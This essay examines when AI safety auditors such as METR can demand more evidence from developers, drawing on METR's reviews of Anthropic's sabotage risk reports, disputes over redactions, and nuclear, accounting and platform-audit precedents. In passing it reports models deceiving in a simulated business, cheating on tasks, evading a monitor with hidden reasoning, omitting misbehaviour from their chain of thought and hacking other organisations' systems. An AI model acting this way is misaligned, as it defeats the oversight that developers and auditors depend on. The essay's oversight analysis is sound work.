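Missing records are the simplest kind of specific deficiency. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, and it revised a past risk rating for chemical and biological weapons for the worse, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An auditor who learned of this could ask for the gap's dates and for the current classifier to be run on any stored traffic from those months. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also lists a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A count of what the monitors found can't include those sessions, so the auditor should first ask whether logs of them survive.

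A search may also miss cases that other people already know about. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists misaligned behaviour by Claude Opus 4.6, such as deception in a simulated vending business and cheating on METR's own tasks. METR counted 19 cheating runs, against five for the previous model, though it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way. Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed some of these behaviours. The missed behaviours were not severe, but METR reasonably concluded that the assessment might have missed worse ones too. A fitting demand would be to run the assessment's detection tools on the known cases and explain each miss before anyone designs a new assessment.

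The developer may have tested a different model from the one in use, or may rely on results from an older one. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 that its alignment was unlikely to be dramatically different. METR, which had private information about the changes in scale and training, thought they were too large for this argument to provide strong assurance. It suggested that Anthropic cite earlier experiments in which comparable changes had not changed alignment-related behaviour. If no such experiments existed, the auditor could ask for a few identical tests on both models. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit conclusions state the conditions they depend on and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold, so that the auditor doesn't have to argue the point each time.

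Weak elicitation justifies a demand when a stronger attempt could plausibly elicit the capability. Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4.6 could not hide its reasoning well did not include tests with fine-tuning or similarly strong methods. METR had a concrete reason to worry, because in its preliminary tests Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade a monitor when its written reasoning was switched off. Repeating one of the hidden-reasoning tests after fine-tuning would address this concern. Repeating all of Anthropic's tests with stronger elicitation would take far more work and mostly answer other questions.

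Sometimes two sets of records disagree. The hypothetical monitor covered 10 million transcripts, but the company's billing system might show that agents started 10.6 million sessions. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as sessions that crashed before the agent did anything. The auditor should therefore ask for a list of the sessions that appear in only one system, and ask to read a sample only if the company can't account for them.

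An incident can contradict a claim directly. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) reports that METR agreed to spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models hacked into other organisations' systems. If a developer has claimed that its agents never leave their testing environment, one such incident refutes the claim, and the auditor can ask for its full record without statistical evidence. The auditor can also ask the developer to search its other records for the same pattern, since other incidents may have gone unnoticed. Brundage and colleagues recommend that serious incidents trigger a review before the next scheduled audit.

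Finally, a limit on access may prevent any check at all. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes estimates of "effective compute", the computation a model would have needed to reach its performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic used these estimates to help argue that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. Anthropic explained its method, but METR could not directly verify the figures. An auditor in that position can't know what the underlying data would show. It can still show that it has no way to tell a correct estimate from a wrong one, and ask that one person be allowed to check the calculation on the company's premises.

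### Complaints that fail

General distrust does not count as a specific deficiency, even when it is well founded. The Blaze objected to the auditor, METR, because of its staff's ties to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and to people at Anthropic. Such ties are a good reason for disclosure, and perhaps for a second auditor, but the article identifies no error in METR's work. An auditor who says only that a developer has billions of dollars at stake is making the same kind of complaint, and the developer can't tell which records would answer it.

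A preference for another method also does not count as a specific deficiency, just as it did not in *Hyles*. In 2025, METR considered running its own collection of misbehaviour transcripts through Anthropic's monitors. It dropped the idea after talking to Anthropic's researchers, because the behaviours in the collection did not closely match those the monitors were meant to detect. The result would have been weak evidence of whether the monitors worked. An auditor could point to a specific deficiency if its preferred method had found a relevant case that the developer's method missed.

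Some gaps are real but can't affect the result. Anthropic had written that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks requiring more than tens of minutes. METR thought the model might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with very expensive supporting software, such as a system that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts. But METR added that reliable work on hour-long tasks would probably still fall far short of what sabotage requires, so demanding the 1,000-attempt test would have added expense without changing the result.

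### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The best public record of an auditor pressing a developer for more evidence comes from Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. Anthropic presented the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for obligations that its safety policy might later impose. It defined sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR reviewed that report, the one on Opus 4.6, and part of a wider report dated February 2026. The last review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026), concerns the danger of a model automating research and development.

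METR graded each problem it found. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue created meaningful uncertainty about a claim but did not overturn the conclusion, and a critical issue was likely to affect the conclusion. METR found no critical issues in these three reviews.

| | October 2025: sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | March 2026: sabotage by Opus 4.6 | May 2026: automated research by Opus 4.6 |
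|---|---|---|---|
| What METR could see | Unredacted report, draft internal review, sample test data, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Unredacted report, draft internal review, written answers to questions | Internal review, survey questions, summaries of follow-ups with staff, some data on the pace of progress |
| What it accepted | Risk very low; model unreliable at long, complex tasks | Risk very low but not negligible; Anthropic's assessment found no coherent dangerous goals | Risk very low; model unable to automate research fully |
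| What it found insufficient | Evidence that the model could not hide simple misaligned reasoning or recognise tests; analysis of how hard some sabotage would be | Sensitivity of the alignment assessment; evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities | Staff survey; case for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields; treatment of partial automation |
| What more it asked for | Details on five topics; interviews to check Anthropic's answers | Clarification on more than two dozen points; better tests of hidden reasoning | A larger, more neutral survey in future; earlier indicators of progress |
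| What Anthropic supplied or changed | Corrected one answer and revised the report; METR's issues fell from 23 to 12 | Supplied test details and revised the report; METR removed two significant and six minor issues | Supplied usage data and examples of the model's mistakes; METR expected it to correct the survey result |

The most productive request of the 2025 review concerned training pressure on the chain of thought. If training penalises a model for writing about misbehaviour, the model may learn to leave it out of its reasoning while continuing to misbehave. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, several of which were about this pressure. Anthropic at first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

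When METR asked, it had no evidence that the original answer was wrong, but an important argument depended on that answer and nobody outside Anthropic had checked it. An unsupported assumption should therefore count as a gap if the conclusion depends on it. If METR had needed evidence of an error before asking, the error would probably have stayed in the report, since the company seems to have believed its own answer.

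The 2026 reviews contain a clearer case of contradictory records. Most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between strong models, so its main evidence was a survey of 16 staff. The company reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But its system card, the technical document published with the model, stated that three had called this likely and two already possible. Anthropic had contacted those five afterwards and reported that they had misunderstood the question or changed their minds.

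METR objected in March that employees might feel pressure to change an answer when their employer followed up on it. During the next review, it learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that 15 people rated the chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR also learned that "below 50%" was the lowest answer available. All 15 could have chosen it while thinking the chance was 40%, which is not very low.

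METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations. These gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure, but it could not rule that out. One small demand therefore remained open, which was to read Anthropic's messages to the five people. That would take minutes and reveal no trade secrets.

### When the conclusion survives the evidence

In May, METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate but its conclusion correct. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do this research, and the public had used the model for months without a credible report that it had largely automated a dangerous field of science. METR wrote that without this outside evidence it would probably have requested much more information, and might have called some of the issues critical.

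This applies the second part of the test sensibly, because a better survey was unlikely to change the answer once other evidence had settled the question. But much of that evidence was available only because Anthropic had already released the model. For an unreleased model, the same flaws in the survey would have justified a substantial demand. The lack of reported disasters is also a null result, and it would be weak evidence against an ability that few users have tried to draw out or would report.

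If an auditor accepts poor evidence because the model turned out to be safe, the developer's next report may contain equally poor evidence about a more capable model. METR guarded against this by judging each argument separately from the conclusion, and by stating publicly that the evidence was inadequate even though it agreed with the conclusion.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR published a review of that section in October. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the review questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

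The same report kept the rating for automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, according to rud.is, because the company's best task-based tests were no longer very informative. METR published its review of that section on 5 November. By then it had finished a separate study of the pace of progress at Anthropic, using internal data much closer to the indicators it had asked for in May than a survey of opinions would be. The pace was estimated to have doubled, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed a threshold in its safety policy for "dramatic acceleration". If Anthropic disagreed, an auditor would have a strong case for asking how it measured the threshold.

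### The circularity objection

Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring rules used in training, for anything that would reward a model for seeking power. METR complained in early 2026 that it had too little information about this scan. Anthropic gave a fuller answer, disclosing that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments and that staff had done a basic check and found these no more worrying than the rest. METR then downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

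The test worked here because Anthropic was candid. If it had replied only that the scan found nothing alarming, METR would not have known about the 4% and could not have named that gap. Any rule requiring a specific deficiency faces the objection that an auditor without access can't show the deficiency it needs to get access. This benefits careless developers, and dishonest ones even more. METR wrote of its 2025 review that it had taken many claims on good faith, and that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review".

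Auditors could avoid much of the problem with random checks that require no cause. They can sample transcripts, as already described, but they can also sample a developer's statements. Suppose a safety report contains 100 factual statements, five of which are wrong. If the auditor picks 10 at random and asks for the records behind them, it has a 42% chance of picking at least one of the five. With 30, the chance is 84%:

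1 − (70 × 69 × 68 × 67 × 66) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.84

Because the developer doesn't know which statements the auditor will choose, it must be ready to support all of them. Its staff therefore spend time finding records for statements, most of which are true. Sampling is also poor at catching one crucial falsehood among many true statements, so the auditor should always check the few statements on which the conclusion most depends and sample the rest.

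Another remedy is to require the developer to supply validation data with the claim. For a monitor, this would include how many known cases it caught, how many items it failed to process and how often reviewers overruled it. METR recommended in 2025 that Anthropic test its monitors against incidents people had found and against models deliberately trained to misbehave. Under this rule, the 4% failure rate would have been in the report from the start. But the developer assembles the data and may, even unintentionally, choose cases its monitor handles well. Preparing good data is also expensive, though a company that relies on a monitor presumably needs to know how well it works anyway.

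A third reply is that the auditor needs to find only a first sign of trouble before the developer has to explain it or open the relevant records. This suits cases like the checklist answer in 2025, where only Anthropic could easily find the truth. But it is hard to decide what counts as a sign, because any archive of 10 million transcripts will contain oddities.

A sign of a deficient search is useful if bad searches produce it much more often than good ones. Suppose the auditor initially thinks a search is equally likely to be good or bad. If 90% of bad searches and 60% of good ones miss at least one known case, finding such a miss raises the probability of a bad search only to 60% (0.45 divided by 0.75). If a different sign appears in 90% of bad searches and 5% of good ones, finding it raises the probability to about 95%. One missed transcript in a huge archive is usually weak evidence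 of a bad search, while three real cases in a random sample of 3,000 are strong evidence, at least for a monitor that supposedly misses little.

Developers might respond to such a rule by keeping fewer records, so that fewer signs exist. The auditor would then need to treat missing records as a sign too, at least where a careful company would have kept them.

Employees can identify specific deficiencies most directly, because they already have access. METR asked Anthropic to let its staff read the company's checklist answers, which gave anyone who knew an answer was wrong a chance to object. It also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle on the risk report, and Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of violations related to sabotage. Anthropic issued an open call for knowledgeable staff to volunteer for interviews, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. METR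 had interviewed only one person by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

One interview is weak support for a long list of answers. Employees who volunteer to talk may also differ from those who would rather not, and some employees have grudges or misunderstand what they saw. A staff report should therefore be grounds for examining the records it mentions, but not for a finding against the company. Private conversations also make leaks harder for the developer to trace.

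Together, these replies answer the objection fairly well when a developer is careless or overconfident, but much less well when it fabricates records and only a few people know. An auditor who must guard against such fraud needs broad access from the start, as in the upper assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues.

### How nuclear inspectors handle doubts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has long dealt with the same problem. Its inspectors routinely visit declared nuclear facilities to compare the country's records with the material there, and they can do this without suspecting a violation.

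Countries that have accepted the Additional Protocol, a 1997 supplementary agreement, also grant "complementary access" to more places at short notice. On nuclear sites, the agency may use this access to check for undeclared material without alleging a fault. At many other locations, it needs a question about the country's declaration or an inconsistency to resolve, and it normally has to give the country a chance to explain first. The strongest step is a special inspection, which the agency can request without proving that anyone is building a bomb, if it considers its information, including the country's explanations, inadequate for doing its job.

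North Korea is the best-known case. In 1992 it declared that it had separated plutonium only once, but samples from a declared facility indicated that it had done so several times. In 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of two undeclared sites that it thought might hold the missing evidence, and North Korea refused. The agency was able to show a specific deficiency because it had obtained the samples through routine access.

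AI auditors could copy these steps, though they would get less from each one. IAEA inspectors can weigh plutonium, analyse its composition and check a country's records against the results. Misaligned behaviour can't be measured this way, so the inconsistencies an AI auditor finds will more often have an innocent explanation. Most AI auditors also have only a contract to rely on, whereas the IAEA acts under treaties between governments.

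### Whether severe harms justify a lower threshold

When a claim concerns mass casualties, even a small doubt seems worth resolving. A rough calculation supports this. A further demand is worthwhile if:

chance that the gap hides a serious problem × chance that the step reveals it × harm avoided > cost of the step

Suppose the step an auditor demands costs $100,000 and has a 50% chance of revealing a hidden problem if there is one. If finding the problem would avoid $10 million in harm, the demand is worthwhile when the chance of a hidden problem exceeds 2%. For $1 billion in harm, the amount in Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk, the threshold falls to 0.02%, and almost any gap an auditor can describe would exceed it.

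But if the auditor applies this calculation to every demand, it will justify too many of them. The possible harm is the same whether the auditor asks for one missing log or for every email in the company, so the auditor can't use severity alone to decide which to ask for first. An auditor with limited staff that pursues every 0.02% doubt will have less time for the 5% ones. Access can also cause severe harm. If copying a model's weights for an auditor adds a one in 10,000 chance of a theft that does $1 billion in damage, the expected cost rises by $100,000. Supervised access on the developer's own servers would avoid some of that risk, which is a good reason to keep the least-intrusive rule even for the most serious claims.

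Severity should therefore mainly lower the standard of proof the auditor must meet to show that the gap matters. For a claim that a model can't help build a biological weapon, the auditor should only need to show that an untried elicitation method has worked on a comparable model. For a claim that a model rarely gives users wrong opening hours, the developer could fairly ask for some evidence that the method would make a difference. Severity is also a reason to settle the demand before release, because an auditor can't responsibly wait through months of public use to find out whether a model helps people make weapons.

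## What happens when a demand is refused or a finding is redacted

Suppose the auditor of the 10 million transcripts asks to read 3,000 that the monitor didn't flag. An employee has described two cases the monitor missed, so the auditor can point to a specific deficiency. The developer refuses, saying the transcripts contain customers' files and details of unreleased models. Under a typical 2026 agreement, the auditor can't force the developer to hand them over. It can consider what the developer offers instead, escalate the dispute within the company, and work out what it can still conclude.

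### What a developer may offer instead

The closest substitute for handing over the transcripts is to let the auditor read them under supervision on the developer's premises, without copying anything. If the auditor chooses the sample, this provides almost as much evidence as having the files. One person could read 3,000 transcripts in a week or so. But the auditor can't run its own software on them or return to them later with new questions.

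The developer may prefer to have its own staff run a query that the auditor has written, such as a search for every unflagged transcript in which an agent used a password without permission. The auditor then has to trust that the staff ran the query as written and on the whole archive. The auditor can plant known cases to test the query and how the staff ran it, but finding them all wouldn't show that the archive is complete. A query also misses kinds of misconduct that the auditor didn't think to describe, which someone reading a random sample might notice.

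A summary written by the developer's staff is much weaker evidence than the transcripts themselves, because the staff decide what to include. The auditor can check the summary against other records, but a summary that matches them may still leave out the worst case. The summary is more useful if the auditor can pick ten of the summarised transcripts at random and read them in full.

An attestation, a formal statement by the developer that something is true, proves only that the developer was willing to make it. It still has some value, because a false statement may expose the company to a lawsuit, which gives the person who signs it a reason to check first. Precise attestations are worth more than vague ones. A company that never looked for serious cases can truthfully say it is not aware of any, but if it states that on a given date it searched all 10 million transcripts for misused passwords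 and found none, someone can later repeat the search. International auditing standards require accountants to obtain written statements from a company's managers, but do not treat them as sufficient evidence on their own.

The auditor can also use the offers to judge the refusal. Trade secrets and customers' privacy are good reasons not to hand over copies, but weaker reasons to refuse a supervised look at a sample from which staff have removed customers' names. A developer that refuses even that should have to explain why.

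### Who settles the dispute

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI has the clearest published dispute procedure of the 2026 agreements. Transluce first takes a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company. If that isn't enough, Transluce can also raise its concerns with the committee directly.

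The committee is a sensible place to send a serious dispute, because its members don't run the teams under review. OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee could delay a model's release over safety concerns, so it has some power to act. But it is still part of the organisation Transluce is assessing, and the published terms do not mention an outside arbitrator. In a six-week pilot, a slow answer can also have the same effect as a refusal. If the committee takes three weeks to grant access to a set of transcripts, Transluce will lose half its working time.

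An auditor could reduce this problem by agreeing on deadlines with the developer in advance. The contract might give the developer two working days to answer a request and another three for an appeal, after which the auditor may record the request as refused.

### Who controls the report

A developer can give an auditor all the access they want and still stop the public from learning what the auditor found. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. One of Reuters'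 sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, although the company did reserve the right to approve new firms' reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The sources were anonymous, but Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common in business, and how much they restrict an auditor depends on what the developer counts as confidential.

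The practice OpenAI described did not cover all of its earlier work with auditors. According to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report after the stress test of its monitoring in July and August, but agreed to publish only a broad summary. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI could redact the summary and that METR and Redwood were not free to disclose the redactions independently.

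Developers have good reasons to keep some findings private. As Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains, some safety information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power or training. Anthropic's solution is to let evaluators see the information and publish reasoned conclusions about the risk. The public then has to trust the evaluator's judgement about the withheld information, so it needs to know how much was withheld.

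The terms that emerged in October and November differ on this point:

| Arrangement | Who decides whether to publish | What the developer may have removed | What the auditor may say about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | METR; Anthropic has no veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Narrowly defined material | METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing its content |
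| Anthropic and first-tier evaluators | Anthropic must approve publication | Potentially the whole report | No specific right reported |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Apollo plans two reports with its own conclusions | Confidential information, including supporting evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
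| OpenAI and Transluce | Transluce has editorial control | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Anthropic's first tier, which Reuters describes as narrowly scoped investigations, includes SecureBio's review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report. Readers of a favourable review from this tier cannot assume that an unfavourable one would have been published. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Second-tier evaluators can already publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.

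Transluce's agreement lets it study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but, unusually, bars it from publishing any results about that model. Suppose OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception in every released model but miss it in the internal one. Transluce's public report could truthfully say that the tests worked on the released models, and readers would not learn about the failure. The Safety and Security Committee receives the unredacted findings, so OpenAI's overseers would have a chance to act, but this does not help a customer or regulator who wants to know whether the company's internal use of AI is safe.

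The right to explain how a redaction affects a conclusion is useful even though the auditor can't publish what was removed. If Apollo concludes that training did not encourage subversion and OpenAI removes the supporting figures, Apollo can state that readers now have to take the conclusion on trust. That can stop OpenAI from presenting the report as evidence that anyone can check.

The developer can also affect when a report appears. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, include time to fix findings before publication. Security researchers commonly accept such delays because publishing a way round a filter before the company has fixed it would help attackers. This reason doesn't apply to a finding that managers skipped a required test, since attackers can't exploit it. Delaying that finding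 mainly protects the company, especially if it releases the model in the meantime.

Auditors may also soften a report without being told to. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report on the Hugging Face breach after feedback from OpenAI. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

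### Publishing what employees say

According to terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Boise State Public Radio reports that OpenAI also described a process for obtaining its statements about what assessors have learned informally.

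Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in May. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitor's records and, if it found one, publish the finding based on those records. Without the records, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI might confirm the gap, explain that the engineer had confused two monitors, or decline. If it declined, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to provide an attestation about the monitor's operation, but presumably not what the engineer said.

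A fair argument for this rule is that employees can be wrong about systems they don't work on, and a company should be able to correct a mistake before it is published. But the company could do that without being able to keep the remark out of the report. Apollo could publish the engineer's account as unconfirmed, with OpenAI's reply beside it. The rule also makes it harder to protect the engineer, because a request for an attestation about a particular monitor may reveal who mentioned it.

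An attestation under this rule mainly gives Apollo permission to publish. It adds more evidence when the statement is unfavourable to the company. If a company confirms an embarrassing statement that an engineer volunteered, readers can be fairly sure it is true. When the company confirms an engineer's remark that everything worked well, Apollo has two statements from the same interested party and still needs records.

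### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

Employees also have to decide whether it is safe to talk to an auditor. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

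Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied leaking any. Wang wrote that the dismissals signalled to remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

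OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. In its first statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In a longer statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three AI safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' open letter described, but did not say what the breach was.

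The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, and the researchers may not know everything the company holds against them. Balesni and Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did sign an agreement with METR in November, though it was narrower than the one METR had proposed.

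Either account is bad for auditors. If the researchers are right, an employee can lose their job for helping an auditor the company invited. That problem calls for protection from retaliation, which evaluators requested in their public letter in September. If OpenAI is right, experienced staff either didn't know the limits or ignored them, and colleagues who are unsure of the limits will probably say less. A developer could reduce this problem by giving each employee who works with an auditor a written list of what they may share.

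### Qualified opinions, disclaimers and withdrawal

Accountants have a standard way to report on evidence they couldn't get. They call a restriction that stops them from gathering necessary evidence a scope limitation. Under the international standard on modified audit opinions, ISA 705, an auditor who meets one after accepting the work asks management to lift it. If management refuses, the auditor normally tells the company's board and looks for the evidence elsewhere. If that fails too, there are three possible outcomes:

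- In a qualified opinion, the auditor finds the accounts sound except for the possible effects of one stated matter. This is suitable when the missing evidence could hide a significant error, but only in a limited part of the accounts.
- In a disclaimer of opinion, the auditor states that it can't give an opinion at all, because the missing evidence could hide errors that affect the accounts as a whole.
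- In a withdrawal, the auditor resigns. When management has imposed a restriction that could affect the accounts as a whole, the standard calls for this if it is practicable and legal, and otherwise for a disclaimer.

An adverse opinion, which states that the accounts as a whole are materially wrong, requires evidence of errors. An auditor can't give one merely because management refused a request.

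The same distinctions work fairly well for safety claims. Suppose the developer claims that its 400 confirmed cases were all minor and that its monitor misses few cases. An auditor who could read the 400 cases but none of the unflagged transcripts might give a qualified conclusion that the confirmed cases were minor, but that the developer refused the evidence needed to judge how many the monitor missed. If the developer claims only that its agents exceeded their authority 400 times in total, the whole claim depends on the unflagged transcripts, and the auditor should disclaim. If the developer claims just that the monitor led staff to 400 confirmed cases, the auditor may not need the unflagged transcripts.

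A refusal is evidence of a problem, but it can be weak evidence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the unflagged transcripts contain a serious problem. If developers refuse such requests 90% of the time when there is a problem and 30% of the time when there isn't, a refusal raises the chance to 25% (0.09 divided by 0.36). That is a good reason to keep asking, but it is still more likely that there is no serious problem. If developers with nothing to hide refuse 80% of the time instead of 30%, the chance rises only to about 11%. Each refusal is therefore less suspicious when a company refuses nearly everything, but more of the company's claims go unsupported. The auditor should report the claim as unassessed and explain why.

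Accountants have a stricter rule for restrictions they know about in advance. If a company proposes terms that would force the auditor to disclaim an opinion, the auditor shouldn't accept the work as an audit unless the law requires it to. By this standard, Apollo could not accept a full audit of OpenAI's models during internal use if it could see only part of one model's training. It could still accept a narrower task under a name that reflects the smaller scope. Apollo has said its reports will list the questions it couldn't assess, which is reasonable for a pilot as long as OpenAI doesn't describe the work as covering more than it did.

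When the financial auditor of a company listed in the United States resigns, the company generally has to disclose the resignation and certain disagreements with the auditor within four business days, and investors notice. An AI auditor bound by confidentiality might withdraw without the public knowing that an audit had started, so it needs a contract that lets it announce its withdrawal and give at least a general reason.

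### Platform audits under European law

The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year. They choose and pay the auditor, but they must give it access to their data and premises and answer its questions. Article 37 also forbids them to hamper or unduly influence the audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act's rules, including those on access.

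The Commission's detailed rules for these audits require reasonable assurance. The auditor plans its procedures from its own analysis of the risks and can include tests of the platform's algorithms. It judges compliance with each obligation as positive, positive with comments or negative. If it can't audit something or reach an opinion, it must explain the circumstances and reasons in its report. In published reports, auditors have withheld conclusions on particular obligations for lack of evidence while still reaching conclusions on others. For example, a platform can get a favourable conclusion on how it handles complaints but none on whether it assessed a certain risk properly.

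Platforms may remove confidential information and certain security details from the report they publish, but they must send the complete report to the Commission and the national regulator, with reasons for the removals. Transluce's unredacted findings, by contrast, go to a committee of OpenAI's own foundation. Illinois does not expressly require its future auditors to report what a developer refused to show them, so legislators there could usefully copy the European duty to explain what the auditor couldn't assess.

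A legal right to data doesn't guarantee that the data exist. If a platform never recorded why its moderators removed certain posts, the auditor can ask for all relevant data and still be unable to reach a conclusion. AI auditors would face the same problem with unlogged sessions.

### The American rule on management's word

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, learned from its dealings with Facebook that an outside assessment can be weak evidence. An earlier privacy settlement required the company to hire an outside assessor every two years. The accounting firm PwC judged Facebook's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that a researcher had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

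The FTC's new settlement with Facebook in 2019 gave the agency the power to approve or remove the assessor. It also required assessors to rely on their own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and not primarily on assertions or attestations by Facebook's management. Other FTC orders on privacy and data security contain similar limits. Under such a rule, an assessor could use a developer's attestation to decide where to look, or to explain a record it had already seen, but couldn't base a finding mainly on it. AI auditors could adopt this as a professional rule without waiting for a regulator. They would then have to leave unassessed some claims they might otherwise accept on the developer's word.

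### What pressure remains without a legal right

An auditor chosen by the developer and without a legal right of access can still publicize the developer's refusals. Transluce plans to publish a log of its requests and the developer's answers. If every auditor did this and included the reason for each refusal and any substitute offered, readers could compare developers and notice if one regularly refused the same kind of record. A refusal to share monitoring logs would be much harder to explain if five auditors reported it than if only one did.

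Publicity has more effect when other people act on it. Reuters notes that the companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock market listings. Investors may take a disclaimer on a safety claim seriously if a failure could lead to lawsuits, and a regulator could treat the disclaimer as a reason to use its own powers. The one-page White House Accord is less useful. It doesn't say how companies should conduct independent reviews, so an auditor can't cite it to show that a particular refusal breaks the agreement.

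The auditor can also threaten to leave. Only a few dozen organisations work in the field, so a developer that loses a respected one can't easily find another with the same standing. But it could hire a less demanding firm, and the auditor would lose access that few outsiders have. Auditors would be in a stronger position if they all refused to work below agreed minimum terms. The September letter, which more than 200 researchers had signed by October, was a step in that direction. Yet in November Apollo accepted terms that it said fell short of its own standards, in the hope of getting better ones later. That may turn out well, but it also showed OpenAI that a capable auditor would start work before its standards were met.
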